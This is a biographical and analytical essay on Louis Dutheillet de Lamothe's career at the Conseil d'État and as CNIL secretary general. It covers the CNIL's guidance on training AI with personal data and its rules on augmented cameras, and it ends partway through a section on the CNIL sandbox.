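# Louis Dutheillet de Lamothe: from the Conseil d'État to the CNIL and the regulation of AI

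## Training, posts at the Conseil d'État and the role of CNIL secretary general

Louis Dutheillet de Lamothe is a French administrative jurist who worked for about ten years at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In 2020 he became secretary general of the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), the country's data protection authority. The secretary general runs the CNIL's staff under its chair. He had specialised in town planning and the environment, but he began answering questions about artificial intelligence because ChatGPT was released and the European Union adopted its AI Act while he held the post.

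The Conseil d'État's litigation section judges disputes with the state, and its advisory sections examine draft laws and decrees and answer the government's legal questions. In 2025, for example, the prime minister asked when the government must consult the CNIL, and the Conseil d'État replied in its *Avis relatif à l'interprétation de la notion de caractéristique essentielle d'un traitement* (2025). Members of the Conseil d'État often take posts elsewhere in the administration, as did Marie-Laure Denis, who has chaired the CNIL since February 2019.

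A law of 6 January 1978 created the CNIL as an independent authority. It advises the government and organisations that handle data, deals with complaints, carries out inspections and imposes sanctions. According to the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), it had 303 staff and a budget of €30.2 million in 2025. That year it received 20,150 complaints, conducted 323 inspections, gave 90 opinions on draft texts and issued 83 sanctions, with fines totalling almost €487 million.

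Most of this work applies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a name, a social security number or a fingerprint. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has applied in stages since 2 February 2025. It bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to the risk they pose to health, safety or fundamental rights. An AI system that handles personal data can fall under both laws. When Dutheillet de Lamothe spoke about the AI Act in 2024, it was still undecided who would enforce it in France.

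### Education and posts at the court

*Mr Louis Dutheillet de Lamothe*, a short biography on a conference website that accompanied two sessions on data protection in June 2024, outlines his career. He was then 41 or about to turn 41. He had studied at the École normale supérieure, Sciences Po in Paris and the École nationale d'administration (ENA), which then trained France's senior civil servants. His ENA class, 2008–2010, was named after Émile Zola.

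At the Conseil d'État he started as a rapporteur in the fourth chamber of the litigation section, studying case files and drafting judgments for the other judges to discuss. He was then a rapporteur in the administration section, one of the advisory sections, where rapporteurs usually work on draft texts from ministries.

His next post was at the court's legal research centre, the Centre de recherches et de diffusion juridiques (CRDJ), which follows the case law and explains it to judges and the public. In April 2016 the Conseil d'État (2016) published a volume on its rulings of 2014 and 2015, listing Dutheillet de Lamothe, Nicolas Labrune and Guillaume Odinet as the centre's three heads. The volume's 49 analyses cover subjects from the end of life to the state of emergency. Each explains what was at stake in a ruling and where it fits in the earlier case law.

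He then became rapporteur public in the sixth chamber, for planning and environmental law. A rapporteur public gives an independent opinion in open court on how the law requires the judges to decide, but does not report for the panel or vote. Judgments name the rapporteur public, and his earliest hearing on record in this role took place on 15 November 2017 and the latest on 6 September 2019.

The earlier of those hearings led to the Conseil d'État's decision in *Association France Nature Environnement* (2017), in which an environmental association challenged an April 2016 decree on the authorities that assess the environmental impact of building projects and plans. EU law requires an objective opinion on a project before anyone authorises it. For some projects, the decree left that opinion to the regional prefect, the state's representative in the region, who in some cases also authorised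 or ran the project. The court held that one authority may do both jobs only if a unit inside it has real autonomy to give the opinion, with its own staff and resources. The decree did not guarantee this, so the court struck out the prefect's role in giving opinions.

The court rejected the association's parallel challenge to the regional environmental missions, which were separate from the prefect. The missions relied on staff from a service under the prefect's authority, but for this work the staff answered to the head of the mission, and the court found that sufficient. The judgment records that Dutheillet de Lamothe gave his opinion but does not reproduce it, so readers cannot tell from it whether the judges followed him.

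Other cases were similar. In the Conseil d'État's *N° 410917* (2018), four communes south-west of Paris challenged a decree declaring a project to be of public utility. The Conseil d'État's *France Nature Environnement* (2019) concerned a decree on the list of industrial sites that need environmental supervision. The planning lawyers Vital-Durand and Clément (2019) cite an opinion he gave in March 2018, printed in a planning law bulletin, in a case on how to correct a defective environmental permit during a lawsuit.

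### Commentary on regulators' non-binding guidance

While he was at the research centre, he also wrote for the law review *Actualité juridique droit administratif* (AJDA), where he and Odinet published a commentary in 2016 on two rulings about regulators' guidance. The footnotes in Schmitz's *Le droit « souple », les autorités administratives indépendantes et le juge administratif* (2017) confirm the commentary's authors, page and subject. The subject is relevant to his later work at the CNIL, which publishes a great deal of guidance.

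French lawyers call such texts *droit souple*, or soft law. The Conseil d'État's *Le juge administratif et les autorités de régulation économique* (2016) contrasts a regulator's "hard" tools, such as rules, authorisations and sanctions, with "soft" ones, such as recommendations, warnings and statements of position. For a long time nobody could challenge the soft ones in court, because a claimant could attack only an act that contained a real decision (Le Club des juristes, *Droit souple*, 2016). The Conseil d'État applied this rule to the CNIL in 1989 when, as Schmitz notes, it treated a CNIL recommendation as having no legal effect that a claimant could challenge.

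The two rulings of 21 March 2016 changed the rule. The first concerned warnings that the financial markets authority had published about property investments sold by a company called Fairvesta. The warnings did not prohibit anything, but the company produced serious evidence that its sales in France had then dropped sharply. The second concerned a position taken by the competition authority that allowed a rival of the cable operator Numericable to acquire exclusive rights to distribute television channels. The court agreed to hear both companies' challenges.

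Before 2016, a claimant could challenge a regulator's text if it laid down general and binding rules, or gave an instruction whose breach the regulator could later punish. Since 2016, a claimant can also challenge a text that is likely to have notable effects, in particular economic ones, or that is meant to significantly influence the behaviour of the people it addresses. The court's level of scrutiny depends on the text and on the regulator's discretion. It checked the Fairvesta warnings only for an obvious error of judgment, but reviewed the authority's assessment in full in the Numericable case.

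Schmitz cites the 2016 commentary but does not set out its argument, so it would be wrong to attribute the court's reasoning to it. She does quote a 2017 article by the same pair for the view that the case law opened "une page nouvelle du contentieux administratif" (a new page in administrative litigation).

She is more suspicious, and thinks the court was asserting control over independent regulators by extending ordinary legal review to areas where the legislature had left them free to act. The court set out its side of the argument in a 2013 study, warning against letting public bodies build up a power that no judge can check. That seems a fair point about a regulator that can also fine people, since a firm may well treat its advice as an order.

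The 2016 test appears to apply to the CNIL's how-to sheets, the recommendations on AI and personal data that his staff later drafted. The sheets are not binding, but they are meant to change how developers behave. A developer who objected to one could therefore ask the Conseil d'État to annul it, normally within two months of publication. After that, the developer would have to ask the CNIL to withdraw the sheet and challenge any refusal.

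### Appointment, rank and departure

Dutheillet de Lamothe wrote an earlier AJDA commentary, in 2015, with Jean Lessi, whom he later succeeded at the CNIL. Their careers are nearly identical. *Jean Lessi*, a profile from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists ENA, a post as head of the same research centre and another as rapporteur public, followed by the CNIL from May 2017.

Dutheillet de Lamothe took over as secretary general on 11 April 2020, according to the conference biography, which is the only source for the exact day. No official notice of the appointment has been found. The date fits the other evidence. The CNIL (2020) named him as secretary general in a staff list on 6 November 2020, and in September 2024 he spoke of four years in the job.

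The same biography gives his rank as "Conseiller d'Etat (Master of Petitions)", but these are two grades, and a *maître des requêtes*, or master of petitions, ranks below a *conseiller d'État*. The court's own volume of April 2016 lists him as a maître des requêtes. He may have risen to the higher grade by 2024, but the biography doesn't establish whether he had.

He left the post of secretary general between 11 December 2024 and 2 June 2025. He signed the CNIL's *Décision du 11 décembre 2024 portant délégation de signature du secrétaire général* (2024), and Vincent Villette, as secretary general, signed the equivalent text, the *Décision du 2 juin 2025 portant délégation de signature du secrétaire général* (2025).

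The handover probably came near the end of that interval. The chair authorises the secretary general by name to sign for her. In December 2024, Dutheillet de Lamothe was relying on an authorisation from June 2022, which the chair replaced only on 2 June 2025 with one that names Villette. She would probably have replaced it sooner if Villette had arrived in January. The exact date is still unknown, as is Dutheillet de Lamothe's next post. Villette was still secretary general in a decision that the CNIL (2026) published in January 2026.

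### What the secretary general decides

The CNIL's eighteen members make its major decisions. The secretary general is not a member and has no vote. The members vote on opinions about draft laws and decrees and adopt the CNIL's recommendations. A separate panel of members, the *formation restreinte*, imposes fines. The chair does not sit on that panel, but she decides whether to send it a case. She can also issue a formal notice, which orders an organisation to comply by a deadline.

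What he can do is sign certain acts in the chair's name. The CNIL's *Décision du 2 juin 2025 portant délégation de signature de la présidente* (2025) divides them into two groups. It gives him no authority to pass the first group on to his managers:

- closing an inspection
- giving written advice to an organisation that must consult the CNIL before it starts a risky use of data
- extending the deadline in a formal notice, and various other time limits
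- appointing an expert or a doctor
- referring a matter to the ethics committee for health research

The second group he may delegate:

- acts on requests to use health data
- a finding that an organisation need not tell people individually about a leak of their data
- the handling of complaints, and cooperation with data protection authorities in other EU countries
- the release of administrative documents
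- hiring, pay, the budget and contracts

So he could give an organisation more time to obey a formal notice, but the list does not include issuing one, imposing fines or giving opinions on draft laws.

This list is Villette's, but Dutheillet de Lamothe must have held every power in the second group, because his decision of December 2024 delegated them all to his deputy, Mathias Moulin, for times when he was absent. The same decision let the director of administration and finance sign for recruitment and pay, the head of the health department for health data requests, and the managers of the complaints departments for complaints. It also let the director of legal support and his deputy extend certain time limits under the 1978 law, a power from the first group. Villette made the same arrangement in June 2025, although the chair's text provides for delegation only in the second group. The decision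 of December 2024 does not mention the rest of the first group, but Dutheillet de Lamothe's powers there were probably much the same as his successor's.

Besides signing documents, the secretary general directs the staff who prepare what the members vote on. The CNIL's June 2025 organisation chart showed seven directorates: legal support, inspections and sanctions, rights and complaints, technology, public relations, information systems, and administration and finance. The artificial intelligence department is part of the technology directorate, whose director had "artificial intelligence" added to his title between December 2024 and June 2025. These documents cannot show how far Dutheillet de Lamothe himself shaped any given text.

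He and his deputies also spoke for the CNIL to outside bodies. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2021) records a hearing on digital sovereignty with Gwendal Le Grand, Moulin's predecessor as his deputy. Dutheillet de Lamothe said in 2024 that Parliament constantly called him to hearings, but that he had never met local councillors in his four years at the CNIL.

### The Paris hearing of September 2024

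He made that remark at the CNIL's hearing at Paris city hall on 27 September 2024, which is the fullest record of his own views. The hearing came near the end of a series on AI that resulted from a motion the city council had passed at the request of its Green group. Pénélope Komitès, the deputy mayor for innovation, chaired the session, which lasted a little over an hour. Dutheillet de Lamothe brought three colleagues, including Félicien Vallet, the head of the artificial intelligence department, who answered many of the technical questions.

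The transcript, the Ville de Paris' *Auditions d'acteurs du secteur de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024), is useful but carelessly produced. It spells his name "Dutheillet de la Mothe" throughout and has him refer to the CNIL's "Service fluvial", a river department that is not on the organisation chart. In one place Komitès asks a question about audits and then appears to answer it herself, saying that the work is in its infancy and that she will give the floor to the head of department. That answer must be Dutheillet de Lamothe's. These errors suggest that nobody at the CNIL corrected the text. It is good evidence for points he made at length or repeated, but not for exact wording or for a figure that appears only once.

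He was also explaining the CNIL's position to local politicians, so his remarks mix the institution's policy, put in his own words, with his personal opinions, and the transcript does not always make clear which is which. Nothing he said there had the force of a CNIL decision.

### Recruitment and pay

One exchange did concern a matter within his powers. Émile Meunier, a Green councillor and former intern at the financial markets authority, asked how the CNIL could recruit good people when competing with Google salaries, and how it kept their knowledge from leaking to the private sector.

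Dutheillet de Lamothe admitted that recruitment was hard. The CNIL needed rare skills that were in high demand, and its artificial intelligence department had only five people. It had tried to raise pay, but he said it still depended on motivated candidates who gave up the chance to double their salary in the private sector. Vallet added that applications for the new department had been strong, because younger people look for work with a purpose. But he expected his staff to leave eventually because of low pay, and said he would be content if they stayed two years.

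Dutheillet de Lamothe was relaxed about staff leaving the CNIL. He argued that departures helped recruitment, because candidates know that companies will value three years' experience there, and this attracts people the CNIL could not otherwise afford. He was more worried about those who wanted to stay in public service. He said that about 95% of the staff whom independent authorities hire do not have civil servant status, so they cannot move between ministries as civil servants do. The CNIL had designed career paths for them but could not guarantee their next job.

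The law limits the exits he defended. Four months before the hearing, France's transparency authority for public life (HATVP) ruled on a CNIL employee who wanted to join TikTok France as a compliance manager. She had taken part in the CNIL's inspection of TikTok's website, with checks from March 2022. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-101 du 14 mai 2024 (résumé)* (2024) found the move incompatible with her former duties and cited the risk of a criminal offence. Employers generally value experience at the CNIL, but an inspector may be unable to work for the companies she inspected.

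People also moved from the private sector to the CNIL. Eleven days before the hearing, the CNIL (2024) announced that Michel Combot would become its director of technology and innovation. He came from Numeum, a trade body for the French digital industry, although he had spent almost 18 years of his career in the public sector.

Dutheillet de Lamothe credited Parliament and the government with funding more posts after the EU adopted the GDPR, and said the CNIL should ask for more. In the annual report for 2025, Denis wrote that new European laws had greatly increased the CNIL's workload without any increase in staff or equipment. The artificial intelligence department had grown from five people to six.

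## Guidance for companies that train AI on personal data

Well before ChatGPT appeared, people were asking the CNIL what the law allowed them to do with AI. Dutheillet de Lamothe gave examples at the Paris hearing. Some people had cameras that analysed behaviour, others had software that sorted CVs, and others used medical images to improve diagnosis. These were data protection questions because a person's face, CV and scan are all personal data.

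The CNIL held a public debate on algorithms in 2017, and in 2022 it issued a self-assessment guide for AI systems and a position on augmented cameras. On 26 January 2023, the CNIL (2023) announced an artificial intelligence department of five people, including lawyers and engineers. The department would study the privacy risks of AI systems, help to draft guidance and support the investigation of complaints.

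*ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies* (Blocman, 2023) reports that on 13 April the CNIL opened a procedure to examine five complaints about ChatGPT, including one from the MP Eric Bothorel. Italy's regulator was already threatening the chatbot's maker, OpenAI, with legal action, while France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, argued against blocking ChatGPT. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national authorities coordinate, set up a task force.

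The CNIL published its action plan on 16 May 2023, about six months after the launch of ChatGPT. According to the CNIL's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), many organisations had said they were unsure how the GDPR applied to AI, especially to the training of generative models. The plan had four parts:

- understanding how AI systems work and how they affect people
- guiding developers
- supporting innovative companies in France and Europe
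- auditing AI systems and protecting people

Dutheillet de Lamothe thought the auditing would be the hardest. The guidance led to the how-to sheets, and the CNIL published the first set on 8 April 2024 after a two-month consultation that drew 43 replies. Two CNIL staff members, Leautier and Artola (2024), explain what the sheets require in practice in their presentation *Intelligence artificielle*. For example, a developer may reuse an open dataset unless it is obviously unlawful. If it contains surveillance footage from an unstated source, the developer should find out more before using it.

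A second consultation opened on 10 June 2024, with seven draft sheets and a questionnaire on AI models. It closed on 1 October, four days after the Paris hearing. Vallet told the councillors that his team met developers, wrote a draft, put it out for comment, summarised the replies and sent the revised text to the CNIL's members for adoption.

### Training data, memorised data and prompts

According to the CNIL's *AI and GDPR* (2025), personal data can appear in the training set, the model itself and users' prompts. The training set is the simplest case, because a company that collects and stores names, photographs or forum posts is processing personal data whether or not the finished model reveals them.

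The model is harder to assess because it does not usually contain records that anyone could look up. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers, until it gives the right output most of the time. Those numbers mostly capture general patterns, but they can also retain facts about particular people. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) describes such information as "absorbed" in the parameters. If someone could extract it by means that people are reasonably likely to use, the model is not anonymous and the GDPR applies to it. To treat a model as anonymous, a developer must show that the chance of such extraction is insignificant, both through a direct attack on the model and through ordinary questions.

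Users then add more personal data. Dutheillet de Lamothe pointed out that if someone asked an AI system to summarize the transcript of the hearing, the summary would contain personal data. The provider may keep and reuse what users type, so the CNIL advises people never to enter personal data into a consumer service.

His main example was a model trained on household water records. Somebody asks it about a Mrs So-and-so, and out come her water consumption, her address and the code of her meter. He only sketched the case, but the steps are easy to fill in:

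1. The records link a name to an address, a meter and a series of readings. They are personal data, so the GDPR applies before any training starts.
2. The same name and address recur with every reading, so the model meets the combination many times during training. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, and so does an unusual record, such as a house with a very high reading.
3. An employee types the customer's name, and the model completes the pattern with her details. It looks like a leak, he said, but nobody has broken into anything.
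4. The consumption figure may be wrong, because the model produces likely answers and does not look them up. It is still personal data about her, since the Board's definition covers inaccurate inferences too.

The model's purpose also matters. If the water service built it to answer questions about named customers, the Board thinks it can never count as anonymous. If the service only wanted to forecast demand, whether the model counts as anonymous depends on how easily someone could extract the records, and on whether the model is public or limited to a few staff. A forecasting model has no obvious need for names, so the service could remove them before training.

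It is less clear how often this happens. The CNIL's *Questionnaire sur l'application du RGPD aux modèles d'IA* (2025) summarises 27 replies. Some respondents thought attacks on models were costly and so difficult that only a few specialised researchers could carry them out. They added that an attacker often cannot tell whether the extracted information is true. But 16 of the 27 respondents had mainly legal jobs and none worked in information security, so their reassurance is weak evidence. The Board, citing published research, concluded that people can obtain personal data from some models, either deliberately or by accident.

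### Instructions without a binding ruling

According to Dutheillet de Lamothe, developers mainly complained to the CNIL that they did not understand the rules or know whether their work was legal. They also feared that someone would one day declare it illegal and that their bank would then cut off their funding. The European authorities would take longer to reach a position, so the CNIL had decided to publish instructions first and accept the risk of being wrong.

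Dutheillet de Lamothe described the CNIL's guidance as *donnant-donnant*, or give and take. Developers adopt the protections in the guidance sheets, and in return the CNIL treats them as compliant. He expected the European authorities and the courts to disagree eventually with parts of the guidance. The CNIL would then announce that its position had changed, and developers would adjust. Until then, developers would have guidance they could show their lawyers and investors.

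Ottavia Danino, who manages innovation projects for the city, asked whether the CNIL would introduce a *rescrit*. In French tax law, this is a formal ruling that a taxpayer can rely on even if the tax office later decides that it misread the law. Dutheillet de Lamothe replied that the CNIL had no right to issue one because no statute provided for it.

Instead, he assured companies that the CNIL would act in good faith. He said it answered 1,500 requests from companies a year and would not consider fining a company for following its advice if that advice turned out to be unlawful. The CNIL would go back to the company, explain that the case law had changed and give it time to adapt. The figure of 1,500 appears only once in the Ville de Paris transcript, and he did not say how many of the requests concerned AI. The artificial intelligence department had five staff, so it probably could not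 have answered them all.

A rescrit binds the authority that issues it, but a how-to sheet does not, so a company that relies on one has to trust the CNIL to keep its word. Dutheillet de Lamothe had no vote on the panel that imposes fines, so he could describe the CNIL's attitude but could not commit the panel. His assurance would not bind a court or a regulator in another country either. It was probably still worth having, because companies would soon stop following the CNIL's instructions if it fined them for doing so.

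### The European Board's opinion

The first test of this approach came within three months, when the EDPB adopted an opinion on AI models on 17 December 2024. The Irish data protection authority had requested the opinion on 4 September, before the hearing, noting that the national authorities had no common position.

One of the questions was which legal basis a developer can use. Anyone who processes personal data needs one under the GDPR. Consent is the most familiar, but Leautier and Artola note that it is often impossible to obtain when the data come from the internet. Developers therefore look to another basis, legitimate interest, which involves a three-step test:

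1. The developer has a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a chatbot to assist users.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest, and no less intrusive method would do.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override the developer's interest.

The CNIL's drafts of June 2024 had already accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for training, and the Board now did the same, so the CNIL did not have to reverse its position. It still revised the drafts to add the Board's criteria for judging what people can reasonably expect and a safeguard on the erasure of data. But this was an easier test than the one Dutheillet de Lamothe had in mind, because the sheets on legitimate interest were still drafts and no company could have relied on a final version and then had to change course.

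The Board addressed the question of whether a trained model itself contains personal data before the CNIL did. In June 2024 the CNIL published a questionnaire on the subject rather than a draft sheet, and it issued its recommendation only on 22 July 2025, seven months after the Board's opinion. CNIL (2025) explained how developers should analyse their models and document the result, and suggested remedies such as robust filters in the system around the model. By then, developers had waited more than two years since the action plan for an answer to this basic question about their legal position.

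The Board also considered models that companies had trained unlawfully. If such a model retains personal data, another company that wants to use it should check how the developer built it, including whether a regulator or court has found a breach. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect its later use. Unlawful training can therefore cause problems for a developer's customers, so the investors' worries that Dutheillet de Lamothe reported were reasonable.

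### The final sheets on rights and legitimate interest

On 7 February 2025, when Dutheillet de Lamothe may still have been secretary general, the CNIL published its sheets on informing people and on their rights. The sheets are fairly accommodating to developers. A developer that cannot contact people directly may publish general information on its website. A developer may also refuse a request to correct or delete data if the cost or technical difficulty justifies it. If the developer has to comply, the CNIL will consider reasonable solutions and may be flexible about the timetable.

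The sheets on legitimate interest and on web scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, followed on 19 June 2025, after Villette had taken over. Inside Privacy's *CNIL publishes recommendations on legitimate interest as a legal basis* describes the scraping sheet as a list of measures that ensure compliance with the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires companies to be able to show that they follow the GDPR. This is close to the bargain described in Paris, but it covers only one principle.

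The CNIL was more guarded about the legal basis itself, offering less certainty than Dutheillet de Lamothe had nine months earlier. *Fiches pratiques IA sur la mobilisation de l'intérêt légitime* (2025), the CNIL's summary of the consultation, declined to state in general terms whether legitimate interest covers the development of an AI system, because the answer depends on the circumstances of each case. Most of the safeguards the CNIL recommends are not compulsory, but a developer may need some of them to pass the third step of the test. A company could therefore follow the sheet carefully and still reach a conclusion the CNIL disagreed with.

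### Objections from privacy groups and industry

Companies (28) and professional bodies (11) made up most of the 62 contributors to the second consultation. Only three contributors were civil society associations. The CNIL did not name the contributors in its summary, and it often reported an objection without indicating who had made it.

Civil society representatives objected to the use of legitimate interest as a legal basis and wanted the CNIL to require consent. They argued that data from users who had agreed would be enough to train models. The CNIL replied that the GDPR does not rank one legal basis above another, and that developers need consent only where they cannot meet the conditions for legitimate interest or where another law requires it. Researchers and civil society groups also complained that "developing an AI system" was too vague to count as an interest. The CNIL partly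 accepted this, and developers of general-purpose models must at least specify whether their aim is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it serves internal or external purposes.

Many contributors argued that people who posted online before ChatGPT could not have expected companies to train AI on their posts. Several wanted a ban on scraping. The CNIL acknowledged that people have little control over how others reuse what they put online, but held that scraping is not unlawful in itself. It did, however, tighten the rules by requiring developers to respect CAPTCHAs and robots.txt files, which website owners use to keep automated collectors out.

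One association made what seems to me the strongest argument on this side.

It pointed out that developers cannot reliably separate sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, from everything else they scrape, and concluded that they should not scrape on a large scale until they can. The CNIL, relying on a 2019 ruling on search engines by the EU's Court of Justice, took the view that a developer whose tools do not target sensitive data has to act only within its responsibilities and capabilities. It must keep such data out where possible and delete any it discovers. If it cannot filter the data, it must avoid sites that by nature contain sensitive data. This would rule out scraping a patients' forum, but probably not a general discussion site where someone mentions a neighbour's illness.

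Objections from the other side were mostly about feasibility. Several contributors said that deleting irrelevant data immediately was disproportionate given the volumes involved, and asked what "irrelevant" could mean for a general-purpose model. The CNIL kept the requirement as a minimum. Others opposed letting people opt out of training without giving a reason, arguing that developers have no contact with them and that the GDPR already sets the conditions for objecting. The CNIL kept this too, as a recommended safeguard.

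The CNIL gave way on other points. The draft had recommended collecting only data that people had "manifestly" made public. In its paper *How-to sheets on the development of artificial intelligence systems (second series)*, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank that broadly supported the drafts, questioned whether this was feasible. The final sheet refers instead to content that anyone can see without an account, provided that people know they are making it public.

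Many contributors also resisted giving precise information about their sources, such as the addresses of the pages they had scraped. The CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (2025) records their argument that the GDPR does not explicitly require it. Under the February 2025 sheet, a developer with many sources can generally just list the categories or a few key examples. The CNIL also suspended its plan for a voluntary register of organisations that scrape data for AI, after many of those likely to join opposed it. Both changes make it harder for people to find out who has used their data, which they need to know before they can object.

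### Open-source models and work in 2026

After consulting on a sheet about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, the CNIL postponed the final version in June 2025. In July it promised recommendations on open source and on how the companies that design, adapt and use a model share responsibility. It was also working with the national cybersecurity agency and other partners on PANAME, a software library for testing whether a model processes personal data.

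The CNIL's sheet *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (English version dated 5 January 2026) applies the same basic test as the Board. The CNIL and South Korea's data protection authority also produced a poster on protecting personal data when using generative AI, which appears on the CNIL's *Artificial intelligence* news page for 2026.

On 26 August 2026 the CNIL released a new version of Genmod, a tool that traces how open-source models descend from one another. A model can have many descendants, because developers retrain it on new data or combine it with other models. Personal data that the original model memorised may remain in some of its descendants, so a person who wants it erased may have to contact several developers.

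## Advice to cities and ministries that use AI

Dutheillet de Lamothe told the Paris councillors that local authorities should take particular care with AI because their services reach into people's homes. Cities deal with water meters, refuse collection and home help, and many organisations would like to train AI on the resulting data. He gave Linky, France's smart electricity meter, as an example of how a useful public project can go wrong.

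### The Linky electricity meter

A Linky meter transmits a household's electricity consumption and receives instructions remotely. Dutheillet de Lamothe called its purpose legitimate because it helps optimise electricity use. But *GDPR and Linky meters* (Marolleau, 2020) notes that detailed readings can reveal when people get up, go to bed or are away. In his account, the public reacted badly, and the CNIL concluded that the settings did not suit the risks. It gave the "public operators" formal notice to change them, and Linky stayed in service.

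The CNIL's decisions support the main point, but its notices went to electricity suppliers and concerned their use of the readings, not the whole Linky system. It sent the first to Direct Énergie on 5 March 2018 over customers' consent, according to CMS's *Les compteurs Linky*. Notices to EDF and Engie followed at the end of December 2019. The CNIL issued these because the companies had not obtained consent properly and had kept readings for too long, according to its *EDF et ENGIE* (2020). EDF held half-hourly readings for five years after a contract ended, according to a written question in the Assemblée nationale.

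EDF then separated the choices, so that customers could agree to daily readings without accepting half-hourly ones. If a customer ticks nothing, EDF collects only monthly figures. CNIL (2021) also recorded that EDF had erased the earlier data of customers who did not agree under the new system. The chair closed the case on 15 February 2021, ten months after Dutheillet de Lamothe became secretary general.

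He told the councillors to avoid this and to build the safeguards in from the start. EDF could have done so, because the CNIL's *Pack de conformité compteurs communicants* (2014) had already set out, for three types of use, which data companies could collect and how long they could keep them. The suppliers had this guidance years before the notices, so publishing advice is not always enough.

### Three sets of rules for augmented cameras

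He said cameras came up constantly in the CNIL's dealings with local authorities, especially augmented cameras, which use software to analyse images automatically. The CNIL treats facial recognition separately, under different rules. France's digital ethics committee, CNPEN (2022), wanted the CNIL to drop the words "augmented" and "intelligent" because they make machines sound human.

He divided the uses of these cameras into three classes, but the Ville de Paris transcript garbles the last one. It has him say that ordinary GDPR rules, "business as usual", will be respected only through laws. The CNIL's *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique* (2024), published in November 2024, makes the scheme clear:

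1. **Uses that need a law first.** These are the most intrusive uses, mainly by public authorities to prevent, detect or prosecute offences. A city may not run software on its street cameras to catch people dumping rubbish unless Parliament has authorised it. Dutheillet de Lamothe compared this with ordinary surveillance cameras, which he said became legal only after legislation in 1995.
2. **Uses that need a regulatory act.** The GDPR gives people a right to object to the use of their data, but a camera films everyone who passes and cannot leave out those who object. For matters within its powers, other than policing, a council can adopt an act that sets this right aside. It has to justify the decision and provide safeguards.
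3. **Uses that need no new text.** These produce only anonymous, aggregated statistics and do not lead to an immediate decision. A metro operator may count passengers to show travellers which trains are emptiest, for example.

His own example of a statistical use, counting passers-by to plan changes to streets and transport, fits the third class. He almost certainly said that such uses need only comply with the GDPR. The GDPR still requires the operator to inform people and meet the conditions for excluding their right to object.

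How a city uses the result therefore matters more than the camera. Software that counts cars for a traffic study can fall into the third class, but if it reports individual cars for illegal parking, it falls into the first. Nice used an algorithm to detect cars parked illegally outside schools, and the CNIL found the system unlawful in May 2025. According to the CNIL, the Conseil d'État rejected the city's appeal on 30 January 2026, holding that the law allows cameras in the street but not systematic automated analysis of their images. The ruling came after Dutheillet de Lamothe had left his post, but it confirmed the strictest part of the position he had explained in Paris.

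### The Olympic trial and the cameras in tobacco shops

For the Paris 2024 Olympics, Parliament passed the kind of law that the first class requires. The law of 19 May 2023 let the police, fire services and transport security staff use augmented cameras at large sporting, recreational and cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious danger. A decree limited the software to detecting eight things:

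- abandoned objects
- weapons
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a prohibited area
- a person on the ground
- a crowd movement
- excessive crowding
- a fire

The software could alert staff, but an alert could not by itself justify a decision about anyone. The law prohibited facial recognition and automated links to other databases. The prefect (in Paris, the prefect of police) had to authorise each deployment for a limited time and place. The law originally allowed the trial until 31 March 2025.

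The CNIL gave opinions on the bill in December 2022 and on the decree in June 2023. Vie-publique.fr's *Sécurité des JO 2024 de Paris* (2023) reports that the CNIL welcomed the bill's attention to the risks of augmented cameras, but wanted the wider rules on filming public places to go further. Services using the software had to send the CNIL a commitment to comply and an assessment of the risks specific to their system. Vallet told the councillors that his team had also discussed with about ten companies how they designed their software, what data they had trained it on and whether it was biased.

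Dutheillet de Lamothe did not say at the hearing what he thought of the results. Komitès mentioned public statements by the Paris police prefect, and Vallet declined to comment. When Meunier asked whether the CNIL had given its view, Dutheillet de Lamothe said only that the CNIL had been heard several times.

The CNIL was also checking cameras outside the trial, which it made an inspection priority in 2023. CNIL (2024) reported on its inspections of the use of image-analysis software such as BriefCam. On 11 July 2025, after Dutheillet de Lamothe's departure, the CNIL took a position on cameras that estimate the age of customers in tobacco shops. These cameras scan a customer's face and show the tobacconist a green or red light. Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025) describes the argument that these devices protect privacy because they do not store images or send them to outside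 servers.

The CNIL nevertheless found the cameras neither necessary nor proportionate. They can only estimate age, and tobacconists must ask for proof of age in any case. Biometric Update's *Age estimation at the shop, age verification online* says an anti-smoking group that criticised the cameras misunderstood the technology. Even if that is right, it does not answer the CNIL's point about necessity, because tobacconists would still have to ask for proof however accurate the cameras were.

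### Objections to the camera rules

Some critics thought the CNIL was ready to allow too much. When it consulted on its position on smart cameras in 2022, the think tank Renaissance Numérique urged it not to open "a new breach" in the rule of law (*Caméras intelligentes*, 2022). The CNIL shared some of this concern. Its final position, ActuIA reports, warned against a disproportionate spread of cameras that would change people's relationship with public space.

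Dutheillet de Lamothe argued that automated surveillance of public places should develop only by political choice. This addresses the fear that a city will quietly add software to its existing cameras. It is less convincing to anyone who thinks Parliament should never authorise such surveillance, since a majority can vote to allow it, as it did for the Olympics.

Other critics found the law too slow. The table of contents of an Assemblée nationale report, which deputies presented in April 2023, describes the cameras' potential as real, the legal void around them as "regrettable" and the results of recent trials as mixed. The deputies' complaint was really about Parliament, which they thought should fill the void. In its *Réponse à consultation* (2022), the retail federation PERIFEM welcomed the CNIL's consultation as a first step towards greater legal certainty. This matches Dutheillet de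 Lamothe's remark that the people he dealt with complain about the number of rules at first and then want to know what to do.

### The sandbox and the Nantes water project

The CNIL offers two kinds of close support for projects that raise difficult questions: a sandbox and enhanced support. The sandbox has a theme, and Dutheillet de Lamothe listed the themes as health, education and then AI in public administration. Enhanced support is open to projects on any subject. He said the CNIL usually issued two calls for projects a year, though it was not obliged to.

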